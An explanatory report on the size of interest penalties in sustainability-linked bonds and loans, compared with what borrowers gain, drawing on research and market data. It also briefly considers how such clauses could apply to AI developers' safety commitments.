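# The size of sustainability-linked interest penalties compared with what borrowers gain

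## How a bond or loan ties interest to a sustainability target

The interest on a sustainability-linked bond or loan depends partly on whether the borrower meets a target it has named, such as a cut in its greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year. If it misses the target, it usually pays slightly more interest. The borrower can spend the money on anything, whereas the issuer of a green bond must spend the proceeds on environmental projects. The interest on a green bond stays the same whatever happens to the issuer's emissions.

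The extra interest is typically 25 basis points (a quarter of one percentage point) on a bond and less on a loan. A penalty this small may not change what a company does, or even outweigh what the company gains by agreeing to it.

### Coupon, yield and margin

A company that issues a bond borrows from many investors at once. It pays them yearly interest, called the coupon, which is a percentage of the bond's face value, and repays the face value when the bond matures. The yield is the return an investor earns given the price they paid for the bond, so it can differ from the coupon.

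In October 2020, a financing arm of Enel, the Italian energy group, sold a seven-year bond with a 1% coupon at 97.75 per 100 of face value. *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) uses it as an example of a typical deal. Buyers who held the bond to maturity would collect 1 a year and gain a further 2.25 at the end, a yield of about 1.34% a year (assuming annual coupons). That yield is the issuer's cost of borrowing. Testing whether investors accept less interest in return for a sustainability promise therefore means comparing yields, because comparing coupons can mislead.

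Markets measure these small differences in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 25 basis points on $1 billion come to $2.5 million a year.

A company negotiates a loan directly with a bank or a group of banks. It usually pays a floating interest rate, made up of a reference rate that moves with the market and a margin that compensates the banks for the risk of lending to it. With a reference rate of 3% and a margin of 1.5%, the company pays 4.5%. A sustainability clause changes only the margin. If the loan is a revolving credit facility, a credit line that the company can draw, repay and draw again, the company pays the margin only on the amount it has drawn, so a change in the margin costs it nothing while the line is unused.

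A bond issuer also publishes its terms and later its results, whereas a loan borrower can share its results privately with its lenders, who often help choose the targets. One or more of the banks may act as "sustainability coordinator", advising the borrower on targets and passing questions between it and the other lenders. The borrower and its banks can also agree in advance how to revise the targets if, say, a merger changes the business. Bond documents can provide for mergers too, but renegotiating with bondholders is much harder because there are many of them and they change over time.

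### One bond from start to finish

Two sets of principles describe how these debts should work. For bonds, the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade association, publishes the *Sustainability-Linked Bond Principles* (2024). For loans, the Loan Market Association (LMA) wrote the *Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025) with its Asia-Pacific and American counterparts. Both are voluntary, though *LMA publishes new edition of the Sustainability Linked Loan Principles*, from the law-firm digest Mondaq, describes the loan version as the definitive guide in practice. The two documents share a structure, which Enel's bond illustrates.

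The issuer first chooses an indicator, as Enel did with the share of its installed generating capacity that is renewable. ICMA asks for an indicator that matters to the core business, that management controls, and that outsiders can verify and compare with an external reference. It also asks for at least three years of past values where possible, so that investors can see how the indicator was already changing. Of the 336 bonds that Berrada and colleagues identified between December 2018 and February 2022, about 85% had purely environmental targets, and greenhouse gas emissions were by far the most common indicator.

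The issuer then sets a target, the level the indicator must reach. Enel, for example, promised 60% renewable capacity by 2022. Under ICMA's principles, a target should go beyond business as usual, and the issuer should set it against some combination of its own record, its peers and the relevant science. If the issuer would have reached the target anyway, the size of the penalty hardly matters, because the issuer never expects to pay it. Folker de Witte (2026) points out in *Is it time to regulate sustainability-linked bonds?*, a summary of a policy brief from the Florence School of Banking and Finance, that outsiders find it difficult to tell how ambitious a target is. De Witte adds that targets often leave out Scope 3 emissions, those of a company's suppliers and customers, which are usually the larger share.

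The issuer also sets the date on which the target falls due, called the target observation date. This determines the dates for publishing the result and notifying the trustee who represents the bondholders, as well as when any higher coupon starts to accrue and when investors first receive it. An earlier observation date leaves more time for a higher coupon to accrue. Enel's target fell due a little over two years into a seven-year bond, which left almost five years for a higher coupon. If the same target had fallen due in 2026, less than one year would have remained.

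An outsider, typically an auditor or a consultant, then checks whether the borrower met the target. ICMA treats this check as a necessary part of the bond, but only recommends getting an outside opinion before the sale on whether the target is ambitious. The LMA makes the same distinction for loans.

Finally, the result determines whether the interest changes. If Enel had missed its target, its coupon would have risen from 1% to 1.25% until the bond matured in October 2027, and an investor with 100,000 of face value would have received 1,250 a year instead of 1,000. Enel reported 63% in December 2022, so the coupon stayed at 1%. Tesco's *Satisfaction of 2029 ESG Note GHG KPI Condition*, a notice to investors dated 2 July 2026, put the supermarket group's greenhouse gas indicator at 68% against a required 60%, so the interest on its €750 million of notes also remains unchanged, at 0.375%.

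GlobalCapital's *Sustainability-linked finance's next big test* reported that two issuers had missed their targets in a single week, with hundreds more bonds still to be reviewed. But a manager at PIMCO, a large bond investor, said in Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition* that most bonds with a 2025 observation date looked on track. A high pass rate is hard to interpret, because effective penalties and easy targets would both produce one.

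### Bonds step up, loans often move both ways

Almost 95% of the bonds in Berrada and colleagues' sample have a step-up, a rise in the coupon after a missed target. Only 2.21% have a step-down, a cut in the coupon that rewards the issuer for success. A few keep the coupon unchanged and instead require the company to buy carbon offsets or give money to charity.

Loans use a margin ratchet, a clause that changes the margin according to the borrower's performance. According to LMA, the margin often falls when the borrower meets its target and rises when it misses. If a loan has a margin of 150 basis points and a ratchet of 5 in each direction, the borrower pays 145 after meeting the target and 155 after missing it. Some loans add a neutral bracket, a middle range of results in which the margin stays at 150. LMA also recommends a new target for each year of the loan, so a borrower can lose the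 discount one year and regain it the next. A bond usually has one or two test dates, and a step-up like the one in Enel's bond lasts until maturity.

A loan that ties interest to sustainability targets may carry no real penalty for missing them. Under LMA's *Guidance on Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles* (2025), a borrower that misses its targets is expected to lose any discount it had earned, and a premium "may" also apply. If the loan has a discount but no premium, the most the company can pay is the ordinary rate it would have paid anyway.

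Offering a discount instead of a penalty does not in itself weaken the incentive. A company's incentive should depend on the gap between what it pays if it meets the target and what it pays if it misses, and a discount of 10 basis points creates the same gap as a penalty of 10. Berrada and colleagues show formally that replacing the penalty with such a bonus leaves the incentive unchanged. The difference is in who bears the cost. A borrower that can only win a discount risks only the expense of reporting and verification, and its banks pay for the incentive. A bond issuer facing a step-up bears the cost itself, unless investors accepted a lower yield at the start.

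### What the voluntary principles require of the penalty

ICMA calls the possible change in a bond's terms the cornerstone of a sustainability-linked bond, and a bond without one does not qualify. The issuer must set out the change in the bond documentation. ICMA recommends that the size of the change be "commensurate and meaningful" relative to the bond's original financial terms, but gives no minimum, formula or worked example. The change need not involve the coupon, though ICMA mentions a coupon change as the most common choice. LMA likewise names the margin as the term that usually varies and sets no amount.

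The principles are much stricter about indicators and targets than about the penalty, with pages on baselines, benchmarks and track records. I think the gap matters because they don't tie the penalty to the cost of reaching the target. "Meaningful" relative to the bond's own terms could just mean large enough to notice next to the coupon. A step-up can meet that standard and still be trivial next to the cost of replacing a coal plant, for example. An outside reviewer could object to a token penalty, but the issuer chooses the reviewer and doesn't have to use one before the sale.

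Banks can call a loan sustainability-linked without strictly applying the principles, since these loans are a private product that no regulator supervises as such, according to Eco-Business' *New ICMA guidance aims to bring integrity to opaque sustainability-linked loan market*.

### A market that has shrunk, and a review that is due

The market for sustainability-linked bonds grew quickly. Berrada and colleagues found only one such bond in 2018, worth $0.22 billion. ICMA published the first edition of its principles for these bonds in June 2020. Companies and governments worldwide sold about $16 billion of them that year and about $160 billion in 2021. GlobalCapital's *In defence of SLBs* recalls that, for a while, the prediction that they would overtake corporate green bonds did not seem far-fetched.

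EU issuance of sustainability-linked bonds peaked in 2021 and has since fallen by more than two-thirds, according to de Witte. EU issuers sold €1.8 trillion of bonds in 2025, of which only about 0.8%, roughly €14 billion, were sustainability-linked, while 15.8% were green bonds. Eco-Business reports that volumes in the $1.5 trillion sustainability-linked loan market also fell by more than half in 2023.

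Investors are still buying other kinds of environmental debt. Issuers have sold around €60 billion of bonds under the EU's official green-bond standard since it took effect in December 2024, including €39 billion between January and early October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reports €1.2 trillion in sustainable finance as energy leads investments* (2026). The trouble seems more specific to the sustainability-linked design. IEEFA's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2025), from an energy-finance think tank that still favours the instrument, links the slowdown to growing scrutiny of borrowers' transition strategies and of how the market designs and prices the bonds. ABN AMRO's *Sustainability-linked bond market at a crossroads* (2025) suggests that a lack of common standards may be holding the market back. I wouldn't read too much into the decline, though, because falling volumes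 alone can't show why issuers might be avoiding the bonds. Investors may think the bonds are too weak to hold borrowers to their targets, or the bonds may be strict enough to put issuers off now that the first targets are falling due.

*Regulation (EU) 2023/2631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) created the official EU green-bond label but gave issuers of sustainability-linked bonds only optional disclosures. It also requires the European Commission to report by 21 December 2026 on whether sustainability-linked bonds need their own regulation and, if they do, to propose a law. As of 4 December 2026, there was no sign of a published report.

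The Florence School's brief, which de Witte summarises, recommends against a label for now. A label could help because an issuer with a demanding target has no accepted way to show that it differs from an issuer with an easy one, and the market seems unlikely to fix this unaided. But the value of a climate commitment depends on a carbon price, which a label can't supply. The fixed cost of a label would also fall hardest on small issuers, companies able to commit in private might move to the loan market, and the EU's other sustainable-finance rules don't yet fit these bonds. The brief recommends that the Commission specify what evidence would justify a label later, above all evidence that it would change how issuers and investors behave. That seems the right test to me. But a label that only separated hard targets from easy ones would leave the customary 25-basis-point penalty unchanged, and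 a company can afford to miss a hard target if the penalty is small.

### Why the amount matters for AI safety commitments

A lender could write the same kind of clause into the debt of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The target might be to have an outside body test every new model before release. Much of the structure would stay the same, including the observation date, the independent verifier and the change in interest. The subject matter has less precedent, since fewer than 2% of the bonds that Berrada and colleagues examined dealt with social or governance questions.

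The principles don't specify how large the penalty should be, so nobody can simply copy a figure from them. According to Berrada and colleagues, a company makes an effort to meet the target only if the penalty it expects to avoid, in today's money, exceeds what the effort costs. Say a missed target costs $10 million in extra interest, and a safety programme would raise the chance of meeting it from 50% to 80%. The programme then saves the company $3 million in interest on average. That gives the company a reason to go ahead if the programme costs $2 million, but if it costs $5 million, a company that cares only about the money will skip it and risk the penalty.

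## How large bond step-ups are and what they cost the issuer

The most common coupon step-up is 25 basis points. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, counted 722 sustainability-linked bonds issued between 2018 and March 2024. Of the 427 with a plain coupon step-up, 220 (52%) raise the coupon by 25 basis points, 120 (28%) by less and 76 (18%) by more, with no figure for the other 11. The rest of the 722 mostly use one-off payments, coupons that can move both ways, or donations and carbon offsets.

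Step-ups are more concentrated at 25 basis points when measured by money raised instead of number of bonds. Bonds with a 25-basis-point step-up raised $131.8 billion out of $198.3 billion, or about two-thirds. Bonds with smaller step-ups tend to be smaller, averaging around $217 million, compared with about $600 million for those at 25 basis points.

In two earlier counts, both running to the end of 2021, the share of bonds with a step-up of 25 basis points was closer to 60%. Reznick, Usson and Demare (2022), in *Do Sustainability-linked bonds have a step-up problem?*, used their own database of nearly 200 bonds, built at the asset manager Federated Hermes. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a World Bank working paper, used 208 bonds. Both teams add up the step-ups when a bond has several targets, so two step-ups of 12.5 basis points count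 as 25. The drop to 52% is weak evidence that the norm is loosening, because a different way of counting could explain part of it. In November 2026 de Witte still described step-ups as clustering at 25 basis points.

The average in Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample is higher, at 31.2 basis points, because a few large step-ups raise it. BloombergNEF's *Sustainability linked bonds have long road to drive impact* found an average step-up of 25 basis points among the largest bonds, which make up half the market by value, and only 21 of those bonds had step-ups of 40 basis points or more.

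At the low end, the English housing association L&Q sold a ten-year bond whose 2.00% coupon rises by 12.5 basis points if L&Q misses its targets, Inside Housing reported. One of those targets is to build 8,000 homes. At the high end, Public Power Corporation of Greece agreed to a step-up of 50 basis points on a €775 million bond, and GlobalCapital expected the company to have to pay it (*SLBs fiddly but fundamental*), though a few bonds in Reznick and colleagues' database have step-ups above 100 basis points.

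### Why 25 basis points became the norm

The 25-basis-point step-up seems to have started with Enel. Banks and companies were already tying loan margins to sustainability targets when Enel applied the idea to bonds in September 2019, according to GlobalCapital's *Enel CFO to raters*. Societe Generale's *Enel electrifies sustainability market with inaugural green-linked bond and swap* describes a $1.5 billion bond with a 2.65% coupon, which would have risen by 25 basis points if Enel had missed a target for renewable capacity. A €2.5 billion issue followed within weeks with the same step-up, although Federated Hermes noted that one part of it paid no coupon.

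Later issuers appear to have copied the number. In Sustainable Investor's *Fitch flags growing pains for sustainability linked bonds*, Melissa Cheok, an analyst at Sustainable Fitch, the rating agency's sustainability arm, blamed a "herd mentality". Reznick and colleagues say that issuers and their banks design the terms largely between themselves, with little input from investors. That makes it easy to copy the customary figure, which an issuer doesn't have to defend. A lower figure might look evasive, and a higher one would cost more if the issuer missed its target.

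Lefournier (2023), in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, thinks a deeper reason is that a large step-up suits neither side. On a ten-year bond with a step-up of 200 basis points, a target due in year seven and an even chance of missing it, investors who price the bond fairly should accept a coupon about 40 basis points lower in exchange for the chance of collecting the step-up. But the issuer knows far more than investors do about whether it will hit the target, and it can still change the outcome after the sale. Investors would therefore discount the chance of collecting and accept a smaller coupon cut than the step-up is worth. The issuer would risk a large cost and public embarrassment for too little in return. Lefournier concludes that both sides settle for small step-ups and safe targets.

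This is a good explanation of why step-ups are small, but it can't explain why so many are exactly 25 basis points rather than 15 or 40. Copying explains that better. Bonds with larger step-ups also sell. In Feldhütter and colleagues' count, the 76 bonds with step-ups above 25 basis points raised $39.5 billion.

Fitch found that most issuers use a step-up of 25 basis points whatever their coupon, credit quality or size (Walsh, 2022, *SLBs need to move on from 25bp step-up*, in the financial news service IFR). The figure hasn't moved with interest rates either, staying at 25 through a year in which funding costs doubled for many issuers, according to Euromoney's *Will complacent SLB structures wreck the market?* The step-up would have added 25% to the 1% coupon on Enel's 2020 bond, but it adds only about 4% to a 6% coupon.

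There is less evidence on whether step-ups reflect how difficult the targets are. Nneka Chike-Obi, also of Sustainable Fitch, said in Zawya's *Sustainability linked bond market is growing but pricing model require further calibration* that investors can't tell from the size of the coupon change alone how much a target matters. This is an analyst's judgement, and a statistical comparison of step-ups with target difficulty would be more convincing. Still, step-ups that ignore the borrower's credit rating probably don't track ambition, which is harder to measure. Chike-Obi suggested setting the step-up as a percentage of the issuer's borrowing cost, or in tiers based on its credit rating or the target's importance to its business.

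### What a missed target costs in a year

The table shows how much extra interest five issuers would owe each year after missing their targets.

| Issuer | Debt carrying the step-up | Step-up | Extra interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| L&Q | £300 million | 12.5 bp | £375,000 |
| General Mills | $500 million | 25 bp | $1.25 million |
| Rexel | €1 billion (two bonds) | 25 bp | €2.5 million |
| Public Power Corporation | €775 million | 50 bp | €3.9 million |
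| Enel | about €10 billion (ten bonds) | 25 bp | about €25 million |

Feldhütter and colleagues use General Mills, the American food company, as their example of a typical issuer. In October 2021 it sold a ten-year bond with a 2.25% coupon and promised to cut emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 21% between 2020 and 2025. It also had a $1 billion sustainability-linked loan with a maximum penalty of 10 basis points, or $1 million a year if the company had borrowed the full amount. Missing both targets would cost $2.25 million a year, including $1.25 million on the bond. That would have added 0.52% to the company's 2021 interest bill of $430.9 million.

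Enel met its renewable-capacity target for 2022 but missed a greenhouse gas emissions target, which triggered the 25-basis-point step-up on ten of its bonds in April 2024. Feldhütter and colleagues put the cost at €25 million a year, or 0.44% of Enel's interest expense. The €10 billion in the table is the amount of debt that payment implies at 25 basis points. According to GlobalCapital's *Sustainability-linked debt proponents can’t have it both ways*, only a handful of companies have ever paid a step-up, and Enel could perhaps have argued successfully against paying, since the miss may not have been its fault.

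The same penalty looks much larger as a share of the bond's own coupon. For General Mills, 25 basis points is 11% of the coupon, and Ul Haq and Doumbia find an average of just under 12% across their sample. This comparison leaves out the company's other debt. A finance director deciding whether the company can afford to miss a target would look at the total interest bill, which the penalty would raise by about half a percent.

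Reznick and colleagues object to the flat 25-basis-point step-up mainly because large companies barely notice it, while it can hurt small ones. Their own figures suggest that debt matters more than size. They compare a large, safe company with yearly EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of $25 billion and debts of $50 billion to a small, riskier one with EBITDA of $250 million and debts of $1 billion. If half of each company's debt carried the step-up, the large company would pay an extra $62.5 million a year, or 0.25% of EBITDA, and the small one $1.25 million, or 0.5%. The large company earns a hundred times as much, but the small one's burden is only twice as heavy, because it owes twice as much relative to its earnings. The small company may also have less cash to spare, as Reznick and colleagues point out, but at no more than 0.5% of EBITDA, the penalty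 is hardly severe for either.

One proposal is to replace the flat rate with a percentage of earnings, multiplied by the share of the company's debt that is sustainability-linked. Rexel, a French distributor of electrical supplies, has 47% of its debt in such bonds. At a rate of 5%, it would owe €24.3 million, almost ten times the present €2.5 million and equivalent to a step-up of about 243 basis points. One year's payment would raise Rexel's net debt from 1.50 to 1.53 times earnings, and five years of payments would add only about 0.12, all else equal. A company like Rexel could apparently bear a far larger penalty without putting its creditors at much more risk.

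### The maximum penalty over the life of the bond

A step-up of 25 basis points costs less than 25 basis points a year on average over the life of a bond, because the issuer pays the ordinary coupon until after the target date. General Mills' higher coupon could not start until 14 April 2026, four and a half years after the sale. A lower yield saves the issuer money from the first day, so comparing the two requires spreading the step-up over the bond's whole life.

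The conversion uses two annuities, an annuity being a series of equal payments:

Maximum penalty as a yearly rate = step-up × (A₁ ÷ A₀)

A₀ is the value on the issue date of $1 paid on every coupon date until maturity. A₁ is the value on the same date of $1 paid only on the coupon dates when the higher rate applies. Both discount later payments, since a dollar due in ten years is worth less today than a dollar due next year.

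General Mills pays interest twice a year, so its bond has 20 coupon dates, and the last 11 would carry the higher rate. Discounting at the bond's coupon of 2.25% (1.125% per half-year) gives an A₀ of 17.82 and an A₁ of 9.31, so A₁/A₀ is 0.52. If General Mills were certain to miss its target, the 25-basis-point step-up would therefore cost it as much as paying about 13 extra basis points every year from the start.

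On a $500 million bond, each higher coupon costs the issuer an extra $625,000. Multiplying by 9.31 gives a maximum penalty of about $5.8 million in October 2021 money. This assumes that the company neither defaults nor repays early, and it ignores tax. Using a discount rate of 5% instead of 2.25% makes little difference, giving a yearly rate of about 12 basis points.

Lefournier derives the same ratio, along with a shortcut that ignores discounting and multiplies the step-up by the share of the bond's life during which it applies. For General Mills, this gives 25 × 5.5 ÷ 10, or just under 14 basis points, which is close enough for most purposes.

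By this measure, General Mills accepted a larger penalty than many issuers. Capital Monitor reported that the most common design has a 25-basis-point step-up and a target date two to three years before maturity. Averaged over the life of a seven-year bond, that is only roughly 7 to 11 basis points a year. Issuers can shrink the penalty further. NatWest's *SLB flavours new mechanisms move beyond the plain vanilla* describes bonds that delay the start of the step-up by a year or more, and others that leave it out of the final payment. A one-year delay would have cut General Mills' maximum penalty from 13 to under 11 basis points.

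Larger step-ups also tend to come with later target dates. Ul Haq and Doumbia find that the average target for a step-up falls due 57% of the way through the bond's life, and that each additional 25 basis points goes with a target date later by about 11% of the bond's life. If an average bond doubled its step-up from 25 to 50 basis points on this pattern, the step-up would apply for about 32% of the bond's life instead of 43%. Averaged over the bond's whole life, the maximum penalty would rise by only about half, from 11 to 16 basis points a year.

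Ul Haq and Doumbia read this as issuers trying to limit what they might have to pay. A more innocent explanation could be that a company with a harder target needs more time and is also willing to accept a larger penalty. The effect on the penalty is the same either way, so a 50-basis-point step-up isn't necessarily twice as strict as one of 25.

An issuer may also be able to avoid the remaining step-up payments by repaying the bond early. About 65% of the bonds in Ul Haq and Doumbia's sample allow early repayment, more than five times the rate among ordinary corporate bonds. Many of these clauses are little use for avoiding a penalty, because some apply only in the last three months and others require the issuer to compensate investors for lost interest. However, De Witte notes that some bonds let the issuer repay before the target date. Even then, the issuer has to find the money elsewhere,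 so repaying early to avoid 25 basis points makes sense only if new borrowing costs little more than the old.

### The expected penalty

The issuer pays nothing if it meets its target, so the expected penalty is the maximum penalty multiplied by the probability of missing. Feldhütter and colleagues estimate that probability at between 14% and 39% on average, depending on how hard companies try to meet their targets. For General Mills' 13 basis points, the expected penalty is about 2 to 5 basis points a year, or $0.8 million to $2.3 million in total at 2021 values. These probabilities are market averages, though, and General Mills' own chance of missing could have been quite different.

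Feldhütter and colleagues estimate the probability that an issuer will miss its target from the indicator's past values, which many issuers publish. They assume that an indicator such as emissions changes by a steady amount each year, plus a normally distributed random amount. The average past change gives the steady part, and the spread of past changes around that average gives the size of the random part. Projecting both forward from the latest value produces a range of possible outcomes at the target date, and the share of those outcomes that miss the target is the estimated probability.

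The average probability of missing the target depends on how much effort companies are assumed to make. It is 39% if they carry on as before and 14% if they improve twice as fast (or stop getting worse, where the indicator had been deteriorating). It stays at 14% if the random part is halved as well.

Such an estimate can rest on very little data. For General Mills, it rests on three years of emissions, which were 0.88 million tonnes in 2018, 0.71 in 2019 and 0.75 in 2020. The company's target for 2025 was 0.59. Emissions fell by 0.17 in 2019 and rose by 0.04 in 2020, so the average change was a fall of 0.065 a year, nearly all of it due to 2019, with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Five more years at that pace would take emissions to about 0.43, well below the target, but the standard deviation over five years is about 0.33. On these assumptions, the company had about a 31% chance of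 missing its target, or 7% if it doubled its pace.

Feldhütter and colleagues deal with this noise by weighting each target's own estimate at 25% and the average across all targets at 75%. The market average is therefore more trustworthy than the figure for any one bond. That average comes from about 50 bonds, because they needed issuers with both comparable ordinary bonds and published indicator data.

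They conclude that targets are too easy. The 39% figure is the better evidence, because it is based on the assumption that the bond doesn't change the company's behaviour, and companies would still meet about six targets in ten. The 14% figure isn't evidence that targets are easy, because even a demanding target would be likely to be met if the company doubled its rate of improvement. Actual results up to 2022 seem closer to the lower figure. Feldhütter and colleagues cite a NatWest tracker in which 86% of selected European and American bonds were on track at the end of that year. However, many of those targets were not yet due, and a company on track in 2022 could still have missed its target in 2025.

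If investors had accepted a yield 5 basis points lower than on an ordinary General Mills bond, the saving would have covered the expected penalty even at the 39% estimate of the chance of missing the target. A discount of more than 13 basis points would have exceeded the penalty even if the company had been certain to miss.

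## How large loan ratchets are and whether the loans are cheaper

The margin ratchet on a sustainability-linked loan is usually much smaller than the 25-basis-point step-up on a bond, and its size depends largely on how risky the borrower is. Investment-grade companies (rated BBB- or better) typically agree to a total adjustment of 2.5 to 5 basis points, according to *A Borrower's Guide to Sustainability-Linked Loan Terms* (2023), which the law firm Slaughter and May wrote for corporate treasurers. The guide gives 7.5 to 15 basis points for leveraged loans, which go to companies that already carry heavy debts. These figures cover all of a borrower's targets, so a loan with three targets worth 2.5 basis points each would count as 7.5.

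Reorg (2023), a credit research firm, found a narrower range in the European leveraged loans it reviewed from 2022, where the total adjustment settled at 7.5 to 10 basis points in each direction. Half of the loans it reviewed had sustainability terms, up from 44% in 2021, though Reorg warns that there were few deals that year.

Researchers have had trouble checking these ranges because most loan contracts are private. Du, Harford and Shin (*Who Benefits from Sustainability-linked Loans?*, 2023) collected 1,606 sustainability-linked loan facilities from 2017 to 2021 but could find the size of the adjustment for only 121. The maximum discount on these facilities averaged 4.87 basis points, with a median of 4 and a range from 1 to 100. The sample could easily be unrepresentative, but its average is close to what Slaughter and May report from private contracts.

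There don't seem to be any market-wide figures for 2025 or 2026. Older figures may still hold, since Slaughter and May noted that the adjustments had stayed the same while interest rates and loan margins rose. The 2025 edition of LMA's principles made mostly clarifying changes, according to Slaughter and May's *2025 updates to the Sustainability-Linked Loan Principles*. LMA also revised its template contract terms in August 2026 and said that the "core architecture remains unchanged", as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. These LMA revisions are only indirect evidence that the older figures hold, because LMA doesn't set the size of the adjustments.

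The average discount in Du and colleagues' sample is worth about $304,000 a year on their average facility of $625 million. They describe roughly this sum as the most a borrower can earn over the life of the loan, but multiplying the discount by the loan amount gives the saving for one year. A borrower that drew the full amount and met every target would save about $1.4 million over the average maturity of 55 months, before discounting to present value.

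### A credit downgrade costs much more than a missed target

Many loans also have a ratchet that depends on the borrower's credit rating or its debts. The Chancery Lane Project, which publishes model climate clauses for contracts, gives the example of a €1 billion revolving credit facility with both this and a sustainability ratchet. The margin is 0.50% if the borrower's rating is BBB+ or better, 0.85% at BBB, 1.15% at BBB- and 1.35% below that. A one-notch downgrade adds 20 to 35 basis points. Meeting both sustainability targets takes off 12.5 basis points, missing both adds 12.5, and meeting one changes nothing.

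The illustrative example uses a sustainability adjustment well above the usual range for an investment-grade company. With a more typical adjustment of 5 basis points, missing the targets would cost between a seventh and a quarter as much as a one-notch downgrade.

Real contracts show a similar gap between interest changes tied to sustainability and those tied to credit ratings. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compares two examples. In 2019 Crown Holdings, an American packaging company, signed a loan tied to its environmental, social and governance (ESG) score from the rating firm Sustainalytics. The margin falls by 2.5 basis points if the score reaches 45 and by 5 if it reaches 50. It rises by 2.5 if the score drops below 30 and by 5 if it drops to 25 or lower. On a credit line that HP, the computer maker, took out in 2020, a credit-rating downgrade from A- to BBB+ would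 add 12.5 basis points.

*ESG Margin Ratchet* (Wilkinson, O'Grady and colleagues, 2021) puts each sustainability step in European leveraged loans at 5 to 15 basis points, and each step in the ordinary debt-based ratchet at 10 to 50. It suggests that the sustainability steps were smaller because the terms were too new for either side to risk much money on them. That explanation was plausible in 2021 but is less convincing now that the adjustments have stayed small through several more years of deals.

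A better explanation may be that the two ratchets reflect different changes in the bank's risk. When a borrower reduces its debts, the loan becomes safer and the bank accepts a lower return in exchange, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains. Cutting emissions or workplace accidents probably does much less to make repayment more likely, so a sustainability discount comes mostly out of the bank's profit. This can't explain why the penalties are small too, since a penalty would earn the bank money. Competition might explain that, because a borrower facing a large penalty could go to another bank for an ordinary loan.

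Even the whole adjustment is small compared with the margin. Du and colleagues report an average margin of 154 basis points and an average discount of 4.87 basis points, about 3% of the margin.

### Many loans have offered a discount without a penalty

*Responsible Capital*, a November 2022 report by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, records the direction of the ratchet in 38 loans on which the firm advised.

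| Direction of the ratchet | Europe | Asia-Pacific | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction only | 2 | 17 | 19 (50%) |
| Two-way | 11 | 7 | 18 (47%) |
| Increase only | 0 | 1 | 1 (3%) |

Overall, the loans are split almost evenly between those that can only become cheaper and two-way loans, whose interest rate can rise or fall, but the split varies by region. About 85% of the European loans are two-way, while 68% of those in Asia-Pacific can only become cheaper. Norton Rose Fulbright says that early loans generally offered only reductions and that lenders later insisted on increases as well, to make the loans more credible. It expected Asia-Pacific to follow Europe. These figures cover one firm's clients rather than a sample of the market, but Reorg found the same pattern in European leveraged loans, where all but one of the 2022 deals were two-way.

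Under a two-way ratchet, the bank earns more when its client does badly on sustainability. This is awkward for the bank, so some contracts send the extra interest to charity or make the borrower spend it on a green project. Paying a charity costs the borrower as much as paying the bank, but spending the money on its own project costs it less if it wanted the project anyway. Wilkinson and colleagues also describe contracts that require the borrower to reinvest its discount in ESG projects. This makes the discount less valuable, and few borrowers had accepted such terms.

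The ratchet can also end before the loan does. More than two-thirds of the sustainability-linked loans in Reorg's 2022 review let the borrower and its lenders renegotiate the targets after a significant event, usually with the consent of a majority of lenders. If they can't agree, the ratchet typically stops applying, so the borrower loses any discount but no longer faces a penalty.

### An undrawn credit line carries little or no penalty

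The cost of missing a target depends on how much the company has borrowed. The example here is a €1 billion revolving credit facility with a two-way ratchet of 5 basis points and a constant amount drawn all year. The company pays the bank a commitment fee, which is smaller than the margin, to keep the undrawn money available. If the contract fixes this fee separately, the ratchet doesn't affect it. Reorg notes that the fee is typically a percentage of the margin, in which case the ratchet can change the fee too. The last column assumes a fee of 35% of the adjusted margin.

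| Amount drawn | Yearly cost of a miss, fixed fee | Yearly cost of a miss, fee at 35% of margin |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| €500 million | €250,000 | €337,500 |
| Nothing | €0 | €175,000 |

These costs are relative to the ordinary margin. Meeting the target saves the same amounts, so the difference between meeting and missing it is twice as large, at €1 million on a fully drawn line and at most €350,000 on an undrawn one. The latter is very little for a company that can arrange €1 billion of credit.

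Some contracts adjust the fee directly. BlackRock, the asset manager, has a $4.4 billion credit line tied to the share of women in its senior leadership and the share of Black and Hispanic employees in its workforce. According to Du and colleagues, the fee falls by 1 basis point if BlackRock meets at least two of its targets and doesn't fall below a minimum on any of them. Even if the reduction applied to the entire line, it would save BlackRock only $440,000 a year.

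Undrawn lines matter because many sustainability-linked loans are credit lines. *ESG Lending* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,831 such loans made worldwide from 2016 to 2021, worth $989 billion. Revolving facilities made up 53% of them, compared with 38% of ordinary loans. For 37% of the sustainability-linked loans, the researchers found no public information on the indicators or how they affect the margin. Borrowers with these "low-transparency" credit lines drew on them significantly less than similar companies drew on ordinary ones. Because the margin applies only to drawn amounts, the penalty was weakest on the loans that outsiders were least able to check.

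On a fully drawn loan, the ratchet isn't obviously weaker than a bond step-up. With a two-way ratchet of 5 basis points, tested every year, a borrower that meets its targets pays 10 basis points a year less than one that misses them. The usual bond step-up averages roughly 7 to 11 basis points a year over the life of a seven-year bond. On a leveraged loan with a ratchet of 10 basis points in each direction, the difference is 20 basis points a year. Leveraged borrowers also tend to have large term loans, which they draw in full, and Reorg found that most contracts applied the ratchet to these as well as to the credit line.

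### Most evidence finds no lower margin at signing

A borrower could still gain if banks charged a lower margin on sustainability-linked loans from the start. Du and colleagues (2023) tested this by comparing linked and ordinary loans to the same company in the same year and, in a stricter test, from the same bank. This matters because companies that sign linked loans may be safer or better known than others, and banks would charge them less anyway.

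In both versions, the margin on linked loans is lower, but the difference is not statistically significant. This is evidence against a large discount, but the test could have missed a small one. A discount of 5 basis points would be only about 3% of the average margin, and probably few companies take both kinds of loan from the same bank in one year.

Comparisons that adjust for few differences between loans and borrowers can greatly overstate the discount on linked loans. In their 2024 draft, Kim and colleagues found that linked loans had margins 76 to 79 basis points below those of ordinary loans from the same country, industry and year. The gap largely disappeared once they also accounted for factors such as size, maturity, credit rating and whether the company was listed on a stock exchange.

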